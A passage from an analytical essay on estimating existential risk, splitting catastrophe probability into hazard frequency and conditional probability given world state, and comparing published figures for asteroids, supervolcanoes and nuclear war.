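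Vulnerability causes a similar difficulty. CLIMADA, an open-source platform for modelling climate risk, uses a function that rises from 0 to 1 as a hazard becomes more intense. Salvaña (2025), in *Multi-Hazard Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Damage Prediction*, explains that this function can represent either the fraction of an asset's value lost or the probability of damage. The two may lead to similar average losses for an insurer with thousands of houses, but they describe very different outcomes for humanity as a whole. A vulnerability of 0.1 could mean that a tenth of the population is sure to die, or that there is a 10% chance that everybody dies. Expected deaths are 800 million either way, but the probability of extinction is zero in the first case and 10% in the second.

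An existential risk estimate therefore needs the probability of crossing the threshold at a given severity, instead of the average fraction lost. Engineers already use such probabilities for nuclear power stations, where the threshold might be damage to the reactor core. *Including Correlated Failure Modes in Seismic Fragility Analysis* (Salmon and Whittaker, 2015) describes the calculation. A hazard curve gives the annual frequency of shaking above each strength, and a fragility curve gives the probability that a component, structure or system fails at each strength. Multiplying the frequency of each strength by the probability of failure at that strength, and adding up the results, gives the annual frequency of failure. The UN's experts wrote down the same integral in 1979, but with the degree of damage in place of the probability of failure.

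### From severity to the state of the world

The same method works for existential catastrophe. Divide the hazard into levels of severity, m, and choose them so that each event falls into exactly one level. Then, for a rare hazard,

P(X) ≈ Σₘ P(m) × P(X|m)

P(m) is the probability that an event of severity m occurs in the period, and P(X|m) is the probability of existential catastrophe if it does. The formula is approximate because it leaves out catastrophes from other causes and the chance that the hazard occurs more than once. For a hazard expected once in ten thousand years, the chance of two events in the same century is only about 1 in 20,000. But if a hazard is expected three times a century, the values of P(m) could add up to more than 1, which is impossible for probabilities of mutually exclusive events. Rates are then a better choice. UBC's *Total Probability Integration* (2023),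 engineering course notes, uses rates and also adds them up across several sources.

Suppose a hazard has a moderate form with a probability of 0.9% per century and a severe form with a probability of 0.1%. Suppose also that catastrophe follows the moderate form with a probability of 0.0001 and the severe form with a probability of 0.05. (All these numbers are invented.) The total is

0.009 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0000509

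Only a tenth of the events are severe, but they account for 98% of the risk. Dividing the total risk by the 1% probability that the hazard occurs in either form gives P(X|H) = 0.00509. An analyst who used the hazard's name only for the severe form would report 0.05, about ten times as much, based on the same facts. A conditional probability therefore means little unless its author says which events count as the hazard.

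How much weight to give the most severe outcomes is partly an empirical question. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) reports that the severity of many types of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Hanson infers that for wars and earthquakes, most of the expected harm lies in events that would kill most people on Earth. This is a bold extrapolation, at least for earthquakes, because faults have a limited length and no recorded earthquake has come close to that toll. Still, it shows that a record of ordinary disasters may be a poor guide to the events that account for most of the expected harm.

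P(X|m) still combines everything about the world that the hazard strikes. To separate it out, let s stand for a state of the world, meaning a description of who and what the hazard can reach and how easily it can harm them. The states must not overlap, and they must cover every possibility. Then

P(X|m) = Σₛ P(s|m) × P(X|m,s)

P(s|m) is the probability that the world is in state s, given that an event of severity m strikes. P(X|m,s) is the probability of catastrophe given both. Putting the two steps together gives the general form:

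P(X) ≈ Σₘ P(m) × Σₛ P(s|m) × P(X|m,s)

Exposure and vulnerability are included in s, and the frequency of the hazard is included in P(m). An analyst can describe a state, such as "the pathogen reaches every inhabited island and hospitals have no treatment", and estimate how likely catastrophe is in that state without multiplying exposure by vulnerability. This allows the two to interact in any way.

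TU Delft writes the terms for a flood in the same order. The hazard is a high water level, exposure is the breach of a dike at that water level, and vulnerability is the number of deaths given both. Suppose, using invented figures, that high water has a probability of 1% a year, the dike fails in a tenth of such cases, and a breach kills 200 people on average. Expected deaths are then 0.01 × 0.1 × 200 = 0.2 a year. The 0.1 must be the chance that the dike fails *under high water*. On a randomly chosen day, the dike might have only a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and an analyst who used that figure would conclude that the town was almost perfectly safe. For the same reason, the general form contains P(s|m) rather than P(s).

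The timing of s also matters. The simplest rule is that s describes the world just before the hazard strikes. If a war burns the grain stores, that loss belongs in P(X|m,s) because the war caused it, but if the stores were already empty, that belongs in s. An analyst who includes the burnt grain in s and also raises P(X|m,s) because of it has counted the same loss twice.

Even P(X|m,s) can cover several ways to fail. Salmon and Whittaker give the example of a rack of batteries that could fail in an earthquake because its anchors give way or because a supporting column buckles. Analysts usually count only the most likely failure mode. In one of their simulations of a component with two such modes, only loosely correlated, the more likely mode alone had an annual failure frequency of 4.34 in 100,000. Counting failure by either mode raised this to 5.69, so the usual shortcut missed about a quarter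 of the failures. Adding the two frequencies would have given 8.13, which is too high because it counts earthquakes that cause both failures twice. The same problem arises for a hazard that could end humanity's prospects through famine or through political breakdown. Considering only famine underestimates the risk, and adding the two separate probabilities may overestimate it.

### A robust world and a fragile one

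An invented example shows how much can depend on P(s|m). A hazard of fixed severity has a 1% chance of occurring in a century. If it occurs, the probability of catastrophe is 0.001 in a robust world, with food reserves and working institutions, and 0.1 in a fragile one.

Suppose first that the world is fragile 10% of the time, whether or not the hazard occurs. Then

P(X|H) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

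Now suppose instead that half of the occasions on which the hazard strikes find the world fragile. Then

P(X|H) = 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0505

Multiplying by the 1% chance of the hazard gives an existential risk of about 1 in 9,200 per century in one case and about 1 in 2,000 in the other. The hazard's frequency, its severity, and its consequences for a robust world and for a fragile one are the same in both cases. The world could even be fragile 10% of the time in both. The cases differ only in whether the hazard tends to strike when the world is fragile.

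If the world is fragile 10% of the time overall, the correlated case implies that the hazard has a 5% chance of occurring in a fragile century and about a 0.56% chance in a robust one, a ninefold difference. That would be odd for an asteroid, whose arrival doesn't depend on the food supply, but less odd for a war. Hunger and failing governments could make states more likely to fight and their people less able to survive the fighting.

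Terrorism researchers have noticed the same dependence. Haimes (2011), in *On the Complex Quantification of Risk*, assumes that the threat from terrorist networks and the state of the targeted system are interdependent. An attacker who can find the weakest target will tend to choose it, so the average vulnerability of all possible targets understates the vulnerability of the one attacked.

### What one number can hide

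The figure of 0.0109, if calculated correctly, already accounts for fragile worlds, so multiplying it by a further factor for vulnerability would be a mistake. Any estimate of the probability of catastrophe given the hazard includes some assumption about vulnerability, even if its author never thought about it. Critics who say that such an estimate "ignores" vulnerability may be right about the author's reasoning, but the better criticism is that readers can't tell what that assumption was.

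Readers who see only the total can't tell where the danger lies. In the uncorrelated case, the fragile world supplies 0.01 of the 0.0109, about 92% of the total, although it is by far the less common world. A forecaster who believes this would publish the same number as one who believes that the world is always moderately robust and that catastrophe would follow in 1.09% of cases. They would also agree on every bet about a single event. But the first should look for ways to make the world less fragile, while the second should doubt that this particular fragility exists.

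Readers also can't tell which world the number applies to. In the example, 0.0109 is about eleven times too high for someone who knows that the world is robust and about nine times too low for someone who knows that it is fragile. Even a good average over what an estimate's author considered possible can therefore be far off for the year in which somebody uses it.

"Fragile 10% of the time" is ambiguous in another way. It could mean that the world moves in and out of fragility as reserves run down and fill up again, or that the world's condition is settled and the forecaster is 90% sure that it is robust. Engineers distinguish between these. In the fragility curves that Salmon and Whittaker use, one quantity represents inherent randomness in the strength at which a component fails, and another represents uncertainty about its typical strength. More testing can reduce the uncertainty but not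 the randomness. The same distinction applies to an estimate of P(X|H). If the 10% reflects ignorance about, say, how much food the world could grow without sunlight, a few years of research might move the estimate most of the way to 0.001 or 0.1. If it reflects real changes in fragility over time, research could show what causes them, but the estimate for a distant year would stay near 0.0109.

A reader also cannot recover the correlation between the hazard and the world's fragility from the conditional probability alone. Someone who sees 0.0505 might conclude that the world is fragile half the time, when it could be fragile only 10% of the time but more likely to be fragile when the hazard strikes. A forecaster can easily imagine the hazard striking on an ordinary day and, without noticing, use P(s) where the formula requires P(s|m).

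An author could settle most of these questions by publishing the parts alongside the total, giving P(H), a short description of two or three states, and the probability of catastrophe in each. This takes more work than giving one number, and the parts may be no better founded than the total, but readers could see which parts they disagree with.

### Whether the risk equation can be calculated

All of this bears on a disagreement about the disaster researchers' equation. Cooke doesn't regard it as a formula for calculation, and suggests that it would be more accurate to write risk as

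Risk = f(H, E, V, C, R)

where C is capacity, R is response and f is some function that nobody has specified. He also notes that some scholars think certain uncertainties are too extreme to quantify in practice.

The most forceful critics of multiplying the factors are specialists in risk analysis. US authorities used methods based on a similar formula, Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that such methods could misdirect resources. Brown and Cox (2011) added in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that the formula omits correlations among its terms, which can reverse its rankings.

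The robust and fragile worlds can illustrate such a reversal. Suppose hazard A has a 1% chance of occurring per century and hazard B a 2% chance. Either would cause catastrophe with probability 0.001 in a robust world and 0.1 in a fragile one. The world is fragile 10% of the time, so the average probability of catastrophe given either hazard is 0.0109. Multiplying each hazard's probability by this average gives 0.000109 for A and 0.000218 for B, which makes B look twice as dangerous. But if half of A's occurrences happen when the world is fragile, while B's timing is unrelated to fragility, the correct figure for A is 0.000505, more than twice the figure for B.

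This is a sound objection to multiplying averages, but it doesn't apply to the conditional form. That form follows from the rules of probability, and the correlation is already in P(s|m). Cooke's point about overlapping factors loses much of its force here too. It may be unclear whether a lack of hospitals is a vulnerability or a missing capacity, but a description of the world can mention the hospitals once and leave the question open. Several different quantities have gone by the name of "the risk equation", and it is worth keeping them apart:

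| Version | What the terms are | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard × vulnerability × exposure, in Liu and colleagues | Names of factors | Nothing numerical |
| Index for Italian regions, in Pluchino and colleagues | Scores built from indicators | A ranking |
| Expected loss, in Rumpf and colleagues | A probability, a population and a fraction killed | Expected deaths |
| Conditional form | Probabilities, each conditional on the terms before it | Probability of crossing the threshold |

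An index can still be useful if somebody checks it. Pluchino and colleagues found that an equally weighted index that multiplied hazard by vulnerability fitted the Italian data better than one that did not. This supports using the product to rank regions in one epidemic, but it doesn't make the score a probability.

Salvaña writes that the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability "essentially illustrates" how risk emerges from its components, which is close to Cooke's view, but she also turns it into a statistical model with a probability distribution for each component. She fitted the model to damage from tropical cyclones in the Philippines between 1952 and 2020 and tested it on storms from 2020 to 2022. Its errors were 61% smaller than those of a model with a single hazard, and 80% smaller than those of a benchmark with fixed values. So, at least for storms, one can calculate with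 the three factors and check the result against events. The model assumes that exposure is independent of the hazard, which is reasonable for storms because the value of a building doesn't affect the wind, but not for a war in which the attacker chooses which cities to destroy.

Brown and Cox also object that attackers often know things that analysts don't and so can't include in their estimates. Making the probability conditional doesn't remove this objection. Publishing an estimate may even make it wrong, if attackers read it and strike where the analysts thought an attack unlikely. Barry Ezell, who defended the terrorism methods, replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that this is impossible where the terrorists know more. Their argument is stronger than Ezell's, but it doesn't follow that analysts can't assign any probability. Analysts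 who don't know the attackers' plans can still average over the plans they might have. The result may be a poor prediction, and Brown and Cox would say that it is too poor to act on.

The shortage of evidence is worse for existential catastrophe. Engineers who estimate core damage can calculate or test how much shaking a tank or battery rack withstands, and Salvaña had almost seventy years of storm records. No one has a record of hazards that permanently ended humanity's prospects, so P(X|m,s) must come from models of parts of the problem, such as crop failure, and from judgement about the rest. TU Delft notes that people often use the three terms to frame a discussion when they can't do a quantitative analysis, and framing the discussion may be the most anyone can do for some existential hazards.

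The version with named factors is "not an equation you can calculate", but the conditional form can be calculated once its inputs are known. Those inputs are hard to find, but a forecaster who guesses P(X|H) directly is still guessing them, just without writing them down. Splitting the guess up doesn't make it accurate, though. In the uncorrelated example, if the probability of catastrophe in a fragile world could be either 0.01 or 0.5, P(X|H) could be as low as 0.0019 or as high as 0.0509, a difference of about 27 times, even with every other input known exactly.

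## Natural hazards and nuclear war: the frequency of an event and the probability of catastrophe

People who publish an existential risk estimate seldom say how much of it comes from the chance of the hazard and how much from what would follow. Aird's (2020) public database of such estimates has one sheet for unconditional estimates, such as the probability that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe this century, and another for conditional estimates, such as the probability that a nuclear war would cause one if it happened. In the May 2020 version, the unconditional sheet has dozens of entries. The conditional sheet has six, of which four are about artificial intelligence and two are about nuclear war. It has none about asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics or climate change.

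For most hazards, readers have to calculate the conditional probability themselves by dividing the probability of catastrophe by the probability of the hazard. This works only if both figures concern the same event and period. Aird warns that it is often hard to tell exactly what someone estimated or which conditions they assumed, and that the estimates are not very independent because many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers.

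### What the published figures measure

The best-known estimates come from Ord's *The Precipice* and cover the century up to 2120. Aird also lists figures from a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, in which Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated the chance of an "infinite impact" within 100 years. An infinite impact means that civilisation collapses and never recovers, or that all human life ends. This is close to existential catastrophe, though it doesn't clearly include an inescapable dystopia.

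| Cause | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 770,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,300,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | – |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
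| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0 to 1 in 10 |
| Other human-made causes | 1 in 50 | – |
| Unforeseen human-made causes | 1 in 30 | – |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | – |

Ord asks readers to take his figures only as showing the right order of magnitude, but the two columns differ by far more than that in several rows. The asteroid figures are almost the same, but Ord's figure for supervolcanoes is about 330 times the one in the other column, and his figure for nuclear war is 20 times as high. The table doesn't show whether the disagreement is about how often these events happen or about what they would do to humanity.

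In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods of producing such estimates for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy. Every method scored low on at least one of these criteria. For asteroids, eruptions and solar storms, researchers mostly extrapolate from past events, an easy method that Beard and colleagues rate low on everything except accessibility. Two groups used the same simple, transparent model to estimate the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on someone's opinion.

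Beard and colleagues say that they examine how researchers quantify the probability that a threat occurs, and leave its severity aside. That would be enough if all 67 claims were about human extinction, but some concern the collapse of civilisation or a lesser global catastrophe, and others concern an event, such as a nuclear war, with no stated severity. Ranking the hazards by these numbers would therefore mean comparing the probabilities of different kinds of event.

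Seth Baum, a risk researcher, took up this point in a reply later the same year. In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), he explains that existential catastrophe has some minimum severity, however one defines it, so estimating its probability means studying both the events and how severe they could be. He writes the probability of catastrophe as P₁ × P₂, where P₁ is the probability of the initial event and P₂ is the probability that its severity reaches that minimum. P₂ is the same quantity as P(X|H).

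Nobody knows where that threshold lies, though. One analyst might be confident that a war would kill 90% of humanity but unsure whether the remaining 800 million people could rebuild. Another might be confident that 800 million could rebuild but unsure whether the war would leave that many. Both could arrive at the same P₂, but a better model of crop losses would help the second analyst much more than the first.

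Baum adds that people don't always need the number, because an action that would reduce a risk and has no drawback is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He also finds that the methods that give the best results tend to be the hardest to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox accept this in *Existential Risk Assessment*, their reply to him, but maintain that researchers could easily do better on both counts. They also point out that terms like "existential catastrophe" can be partly value judgements, so two people could agree about the deaths and destruction an event caused and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

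### Asteroids and comets

Scientists know the frequency of asteroid impacts better than that of any other hazard, but published estimates of the risk still differ. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives 1 in a million per century. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article from The Conversation, cites a figure of about 1 in 300 million for an "extinction-level hit", which it attributes to the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti. The article favours the lower figure because it comes from something close to a proper frequency calculation, whereas most of Ord's numbers are personal judgements.

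The two figures measure different things. In *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, Salotti (2022) considers only asteroids and comets about 100 kilometres across. He uses lunar crater counts and an extrapolation from known near-Earth asteroids to estimate that such an object strikes the Earth between 0.03 and 0.37 times per billion years. A rate of 0.033 per billion years is 3.3 in a billion per century, or 1 in 300 million. The figure evidently comes from this rate, which is the long-run frequency of an impact.

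Salotti's estimate of the probability of *extinction* in the next hundred years is far lower, at 2.2 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 450 billion. The long-run rate doesn't apply to the coming century because astronomers can see that no asteroid of this size is currently near the Earth. The largest one in the catalogue he uses is 35 kilometres across, and a giant asteroid would generally take millions of years to drift onto a dangerous path. That leaves giant comets from the edge of the solar system. Salotti estimates that about 1.5 of them have orbits that cross the Earth's, that each returns roughly every 165,000 years, and that each return has a 2.4 in a billion chance of ending in a collision:

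1.5 × (100 / 165,000) × 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹²

Salotti allows for an error of one or two orders of magnitude. His calculation uses figures about comets but none about people. By using the result as the probability of extinction, he sets P(X|H) at 1, although he writes elsewhere in the paper that extinction would be "highly probable though not totally sure".

An asteroid would do about as much damage as a comet of the same size, but he calls the extinction risk from asteroids negligible because astronomers would usually see one coming centuries ahead, giving people time to settle on Mars. A comet would give less than six years' warning. The conditional probability of extinction is therefore nearly 1 for the comet and nearly 0 for the asteroid because of what people could do before the impact.

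Salotti has argued that a Mars settlement could survive with as few as 110 people, but his own reviewers found this hard to believe. The timing is also a problem, because astronomers can't have centuries of warning of an asteroid that hits within the next hundred years unless they already know about it, and they know of none. The remaining possibility is that an icy body among the outer planets is suddenly thrown towards the Earth. Salotti calculates a probability of at most 6.9 × 10⁻¹² for this, about three times his figure for comets. If no settlement were ready in time, the total risk could reach about 9 × 10⁻¹². That is still tiny, but most of it would come from the icy bodies, which he dismisses as a source of risk.

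Salotti chose 100 kilometres because an impact of that size would release enough energy to kill everything on the Earth's surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans, leaving nowhere safe. He thought an asteroid 10 kilometres across could threaten large populations but would leave places where people could survive. Leaving these smaller impacts out of an extinction estimate means assuming that the probability of extinction given such an impact is zero.

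Ord takes smaller asteroids more seriously. He puts the chance that one more than a kilometre across hits the Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. If his entire risk estimate of 1 in a million came from these asteroids, P(X|H) would be about 0.12. His implied value must be somewhat lower because the estimate also covers comets.

The size threshold alone makes an enormous difference. Salotti cites a formula for the number of near-Earth asteroids with a diameter above D kilometres:

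N(>D) = 1148 × D^(−2.354)

This gives 1,148 asteroids larger than 1 kilometre, about 5 larger than 10 kilometres, and about 0.02 larger than 100 kilometres. Each tenfold increase in diameter divides the number by 226. If a large asteroid is as likely to hit the Earth as a small one, lowering the threshold from 100 to 10 kilometres would raise the probability from 1 in 300 million to about 1 in 1.3 million. This is close to Ord's 1 in a million only by coincidence, because his figure is for the next century and takes account of the asteroids that astronomers have already tracked. But the calculation shows that a 300-fold difference could come entirely from the choice of size threshold.

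The phrase "extinction-level" doesn't specify a threshold. *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), an earlier draft of the review, uses it for an impact with an annual probability of 1 in 10 million, a figure derived from a 2004 article by Clark Chapman. Over a century that is 1 in 100,000, or 3,000 times the figure in the Conversation article for an event also called "extinction-level".

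| Probability per century | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | "Extinction-level" impact, derived from Chapman by Rowe and Beard |
| 1 in 120,000 | Impact of an asteroid over 1 km in the coming century, Ord |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet, Ord |
| 1 in 300,000,000 | Impact of an object of about 100 km, long-run average, Salotti |
| 1 in 450,000,000,000 | Extinction in the coming century, Salotti |

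As the Conversation article argues, crater counts are better evidence than a philosopher's judgement, but they are evidence only about impacts. Using 1 in 300 million as the risk to humanity also requires assuming that nothing much smaller than 100 kilometres could end humanity's prospects. That assumption concerns farming, shelters and survivors, and is as much a judgement as any estimate in Ord's table.

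### Supervolcanoes

Geologists use deposits of ash and rock to estimate how often the largest volcanic eruptions occur. Beard and colleagues caution that this record is open to interpretation. Existential risk researchers often cite an estimate by the volcanologist Robert Decker that is higher than most others and that many of his colleagues regard as pessimistic.

Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 is compatible with frequent eruptions that humanity would nearly always survive and with rarer, more dangerous ones. Suppose that an eruption large enough to matter occurs once in 20,000 years. (This frequency and the next are illustrative.) The chance of one in a century is then 1 in 200, so P(X|H) would have to be 0.02. If such eruptions occur only once in 100,000 years, the chance per century is 1 in 1,000 and P(X|H) would have to be 0.1, five times as high.

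The same calculation with Pamlin and Armstrong's 1 in 3.3 million gives a P(X|H) of about 0.00006 or 0.0003. They would have to disagree with Ord by a factor of 330 about how often these eruptions happen for frequency alone to explain the gap between their estimates. It seems more likely that much of the disagreement is about what an eruption would do to humanity, which we can't determine from ash deposits.

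There is little evidence on how likely a supereruption is to cause human extinction. People survived the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, one of the largest known, so extinction is not certain. But surviving a few such eruptions doesn't show that the danger is small. If humans have survived ten supereruptions in 200,000 years, and each had a 2% chance of wiping them out, the chance of surviving all ten would be 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. With a 20% chance each time, it would be 11%, which is low but still plausible. A 50% chance can be almost ruled out, since humans would then have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving all ten.

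If only two such eruptions occurred in that time, people would have had a one-in-four chance of surviving both even if each had a 50% chance of causing extinction. A higher estimate of the frequency makes future eruptions more likely, but it also implies that people survived more of them, which is evidence that each one is less likely to cause extinction. Somebody who raises P(H) on new geological evidence and leaves P(X|H) unchanged may be ignoring part of what that evidence implies.

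### What humanity's survival shows

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies this reasoning to all natural hazards at once. According to its entry in Aird's database, the paper uses only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to conclude that the annual probability of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and likely below 1 in 100,000. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests that this probability is below 1 in a million.

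If the annual probability of extinction is a small constant r, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is about e^(−200,000r). With r at 1 in 14,000, this is less than one in a million, so a rate that high is almost impossible to reconcile with our survival. With r at 1 in 100,000, it is about 14%, so that rate is unlikely but possible. The three bounds are about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01% per century. The last matches Ord's total for natural risks, 1 in 10,000, nearly all of which he assigns to supervolcanoes.

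The bound applies to the product of two things. For each natural hazard, the annual rate of extinction is its frequency λ multiplied by the probability of extinction given the hazard, and r is roughly the sum over all hazards:

r ≈ λ₁ × P(extinction|H₁) + λ₂ × P(extinction|H₂) + …

An eruption that happens once in 20,000 years and has a 2% chance of causing extinction adds one in a million to r. So does an impact that happens once in a million years and is certain to cause extinction. The survival record is equally consistent with both, so severe natural hazards could be fairly common, provided past humans were good at surviving them.

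Past humans lived in small groups, hunted or gathered their food, and did not depend on electricity grids. Using the record to estimate the risk today means assuming that vulnerability and exposure have not risen since. Suppose the eruptions are as frequent as before, but dependence on a few crops and on trade has raised the chance that one causes extinction from 2% to 10%. The risk per century would have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, and 200,000 years of fossils would not show the increase.

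Humanity's vulnerability to natural hazards may just as well have fallen. Eight billion people on every continent, with grain stores and some knowledge of what is happening to them, are probably harder to exterminate than the few people alive at the time of the Toba eruption. So for most natural hazards, it seems fairly safe to assume that vulnerability to outright extinction hasn't risen. Pandemics are a likely exception. Beard and colleagues report David Manheim's argument that past outbreaks may lead us to underestimate the present danger because of air travel, megacities and factory farming, and Ord doesn't count pandemics among the natural risks.

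The survival record is also much weaker evidence about existential catastrophes other than extinction. Hunter-gatherers had no industrial civilisation to lose, so their survival is no evidence about how easily people today could lose one, or whether they would rebuild it. If an eruption permanently reduced humanity to a million people farming with hand tools, that would be an existential catastrophe, but the species would still have survived.

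A more general objection is what researchers call the anthropic shadow. Nobody can observe their own extinction, so everyone who examines the record will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous the past was. That makes the record look like weak evidence that the natural risk is low. But its length still seems informative. If natural extinction were very likely, most people who ever asked about the risk would do so early in their species' history, and few would have 200,000 years behind them. I find this reply only partly persuasive, because it depends on contested views about how to reason from one's own existence.

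### Moderate eruptions in exposed places

Risk estimates can go wrong by equating an event's frequency with its risk, or by considering only the rarest and largest hazards and assuming that nothing smaller could matter. A 2021 study of volcanic "pinch points", in which Mani, Tzachor and Cole looked for volcanoes close to shipping lanes and submarine cables, helps correct the second mistake.

Mani (2023) describes the geological record as humanity's best tool for discussing exposure and vulnerability to rare and severe natural hazards. The record can show how often a volcano has erupted, but assessing exposure of this kind also requires a current map, because people laid the cables and chose the shipping lanes within the last few generations.

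The study gives good reason to expect global disruption from moderate eruptions, but much less reason to expect disruption that humanity never recovers from, unless the eruption strikes a world that is already in serious trouble. If, to use invented numbers, eruptions near pinch points had a 20% chance of occurring in a century, they would need a P(X|H) of 1 in 2,000 to contribute as much existential risk as Ord's 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes. This means one such eruption in 2,000 would permanently end humanity's prospects. That rate seems high, because ships can usually take another route and engineers can repair cables.

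### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is one of the few hazards for which Ord has published both parts of his estimate. He puts the probability of full-scale war over the next hundred years at 5%, and the probability that such a war would permanently end humanity's prospects at 2%. Multiplying the two gives his overall estimate of 1 in 1,000.

Most other researchers have estimated only the chance of war, as Rowe and Beard warn before listing nuclear estimates. They add that most of the existential risk comes from nuclear winter, and that only some nuclear wars would cause one. The table shows four of the estimates converted to a common period, assuming a constant annual probability.

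| Estimate | Event | As published | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman (2008) | Full-scale war after a crisis like that over Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% a year | 2% to 39% |
| Barrett and colleagues (2013) | Accidental war between the US and Russia | 0.001% to 7% a year | 0.1% to 99.9% |
| Lundgren (2013) | A nuclear war | 61% over the first 66 years of the nuclear age | 76% |
| Ord (2020) | Full-scale nuclear war | 5% a century | 5% |

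Researchers have no full-scale nuclear wars to count, so they estimate the probability of one from the steps that could lead to it, as Martin Hellman did. He identified three events in 50 years that might have started a major crisis, a rate of 0.06 a year. One of the three became the Cuban missile crisis, so he multiplied by 1/3. Relying partly on what participants in that crisis had said, he put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 0.1 to 0.5, and gave the same range for the chance that this use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these numbers gives a probability of full-scale nuclear war between 0.0002 and 0.005 a year. Rowe and Beard note that he left out other crises, such as Berlin in 1961, apparently to avoid seeming alarmist.

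The events in the table differ, so multiplying estimates from different sources can mislead. Ord's 2% is the probability of existential catastrophe given a full-scale war, but Carl Lundgren's 76% also covers smaller wars, most of which would be much less likely to end humanity's prospects. Multiplying the two would give an existential risk of 1.5% per century, fifteen times Ord's own figure.

In the usual account of how nuclear war leads to catastrophe, burning cities send soot high into the atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight, the surface cools, and growing seasons shorten. Harvests fail, and people starve unless they have stored food, can trade, or can produce food in some other way. This becomes an existential catastrophe only if everybody dies or the survivors never recover. The quantity of soot depends on the war and on what burns, so the steps that produce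 it mostly concern the hazard's severity, while those from the harvests onward mostly concern exposure and vulnerability.

Ord's 2% could come from many combinations of these steps. To use invented numbers, a full-scale war might have a 50% chance of causing severe cooling, severe cooling a 20% chance of causing civilisation to collapse, and such a collapse a 20% chance of being permanent, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. If food stores halved the chance of collapse, P(X|H) would fall to 1% without any change in the probability of war or of severe cooling. The example leaves out wars that destroy civilisation without severe cooling, which would add to the total.

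Luke Oman, who helped to model the climate after a nuclear war, gave a much lower estimate in 2012. He considered a scenario in which 150 million tonnes of black carbon enter the atmosphere, and put the probability that nobody would survive at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Aird believes, but isn't sure, that this estimate is conditional on the scenario happening. If that is right, Ord's 2% is between 200 and 2,000 times as high.

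The choice of hazard can't easily explain this gap. Oman's scenario is among the worst that a full-scale war might produce, so his probability should be higher than an average over all such wars. Part of the gap must arise because Oman estimated only extinction, while Ord also counts a collapse from which the survivors never recover. If both men are roughly right, nearly all the existential risk from nuclear war comes from failed recovery, and the number of people who survive the famine matters less than what they can do afterwards. Alternatively, the two may disagree about how hardy people are.

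Pamlin and Armstrong's figures imply a probability in between. They give nuclear war a 5% chance of reaching the "infinite threshold", meaning an impact that could set off a collapse and then an infinite impact, and a 0.005% chance of causing the infinite impact itself. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a nuclear war that reaches the threshold leads to an infinite impact.

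Survey estimates are harder to separate into the chance of war and the chance of catastrophe given war. At a conference on global catastrophic risk in 2008, the median respondent gave a 1% chance that nuclear wars would cause human extinction by 2100, ten times Ord's figure, although extinction is the narrower outcome. Dividing this median by another survey's median for the chance of war would not reliably give the median chance of extinction given war, because medians don't combine that way, as Beard and colleagues point out using AI as their example. Suppose three experts put the chance of war at 1%, 10% and 50%, and the chance of catastrophe given war at 50%, 0.1% and 2% respectively. Their estimates of the total risk are 0.5%, 0.01% and 1%, with a median of 0.5%. Multiplying the median chance of war (10%) by the median chance of catastrophe given war (2%) gives 0.2%, which matches none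 of their estimates.

In a 2018 model, David Denkenberger, who studies ways to feed people after a catastrophe, multiplied the annual probability of nuclear war by an estimate of its effects. He took the probability from Barrett and colleagues and the effects from a survey he sent to 31 researchers, seven of whom replied, including him. The result was a loss of about 0.29% of humanity's future potential per year. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051%. At a constant rate, these losses come to about 25% and 5% over a century.

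Both are expected losses, so they don't translate directly into existential risk. A loss of 0.29% could mean a 0.29% chance of losing everything, or a 2.9% chance of a war that makes humanity's future a tenth worse. Only the first outcome is an existential catastrophe under the usual definition. Even allowing for that, Denkenberger's result is too far above Ord's 0.1% per century for both to be good estimates. Denkenberger published his inputs, so a critic can at least challenge the chance of war and the seven survey responses separately.

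## Artificial intelligence: hazards defined by their outcome

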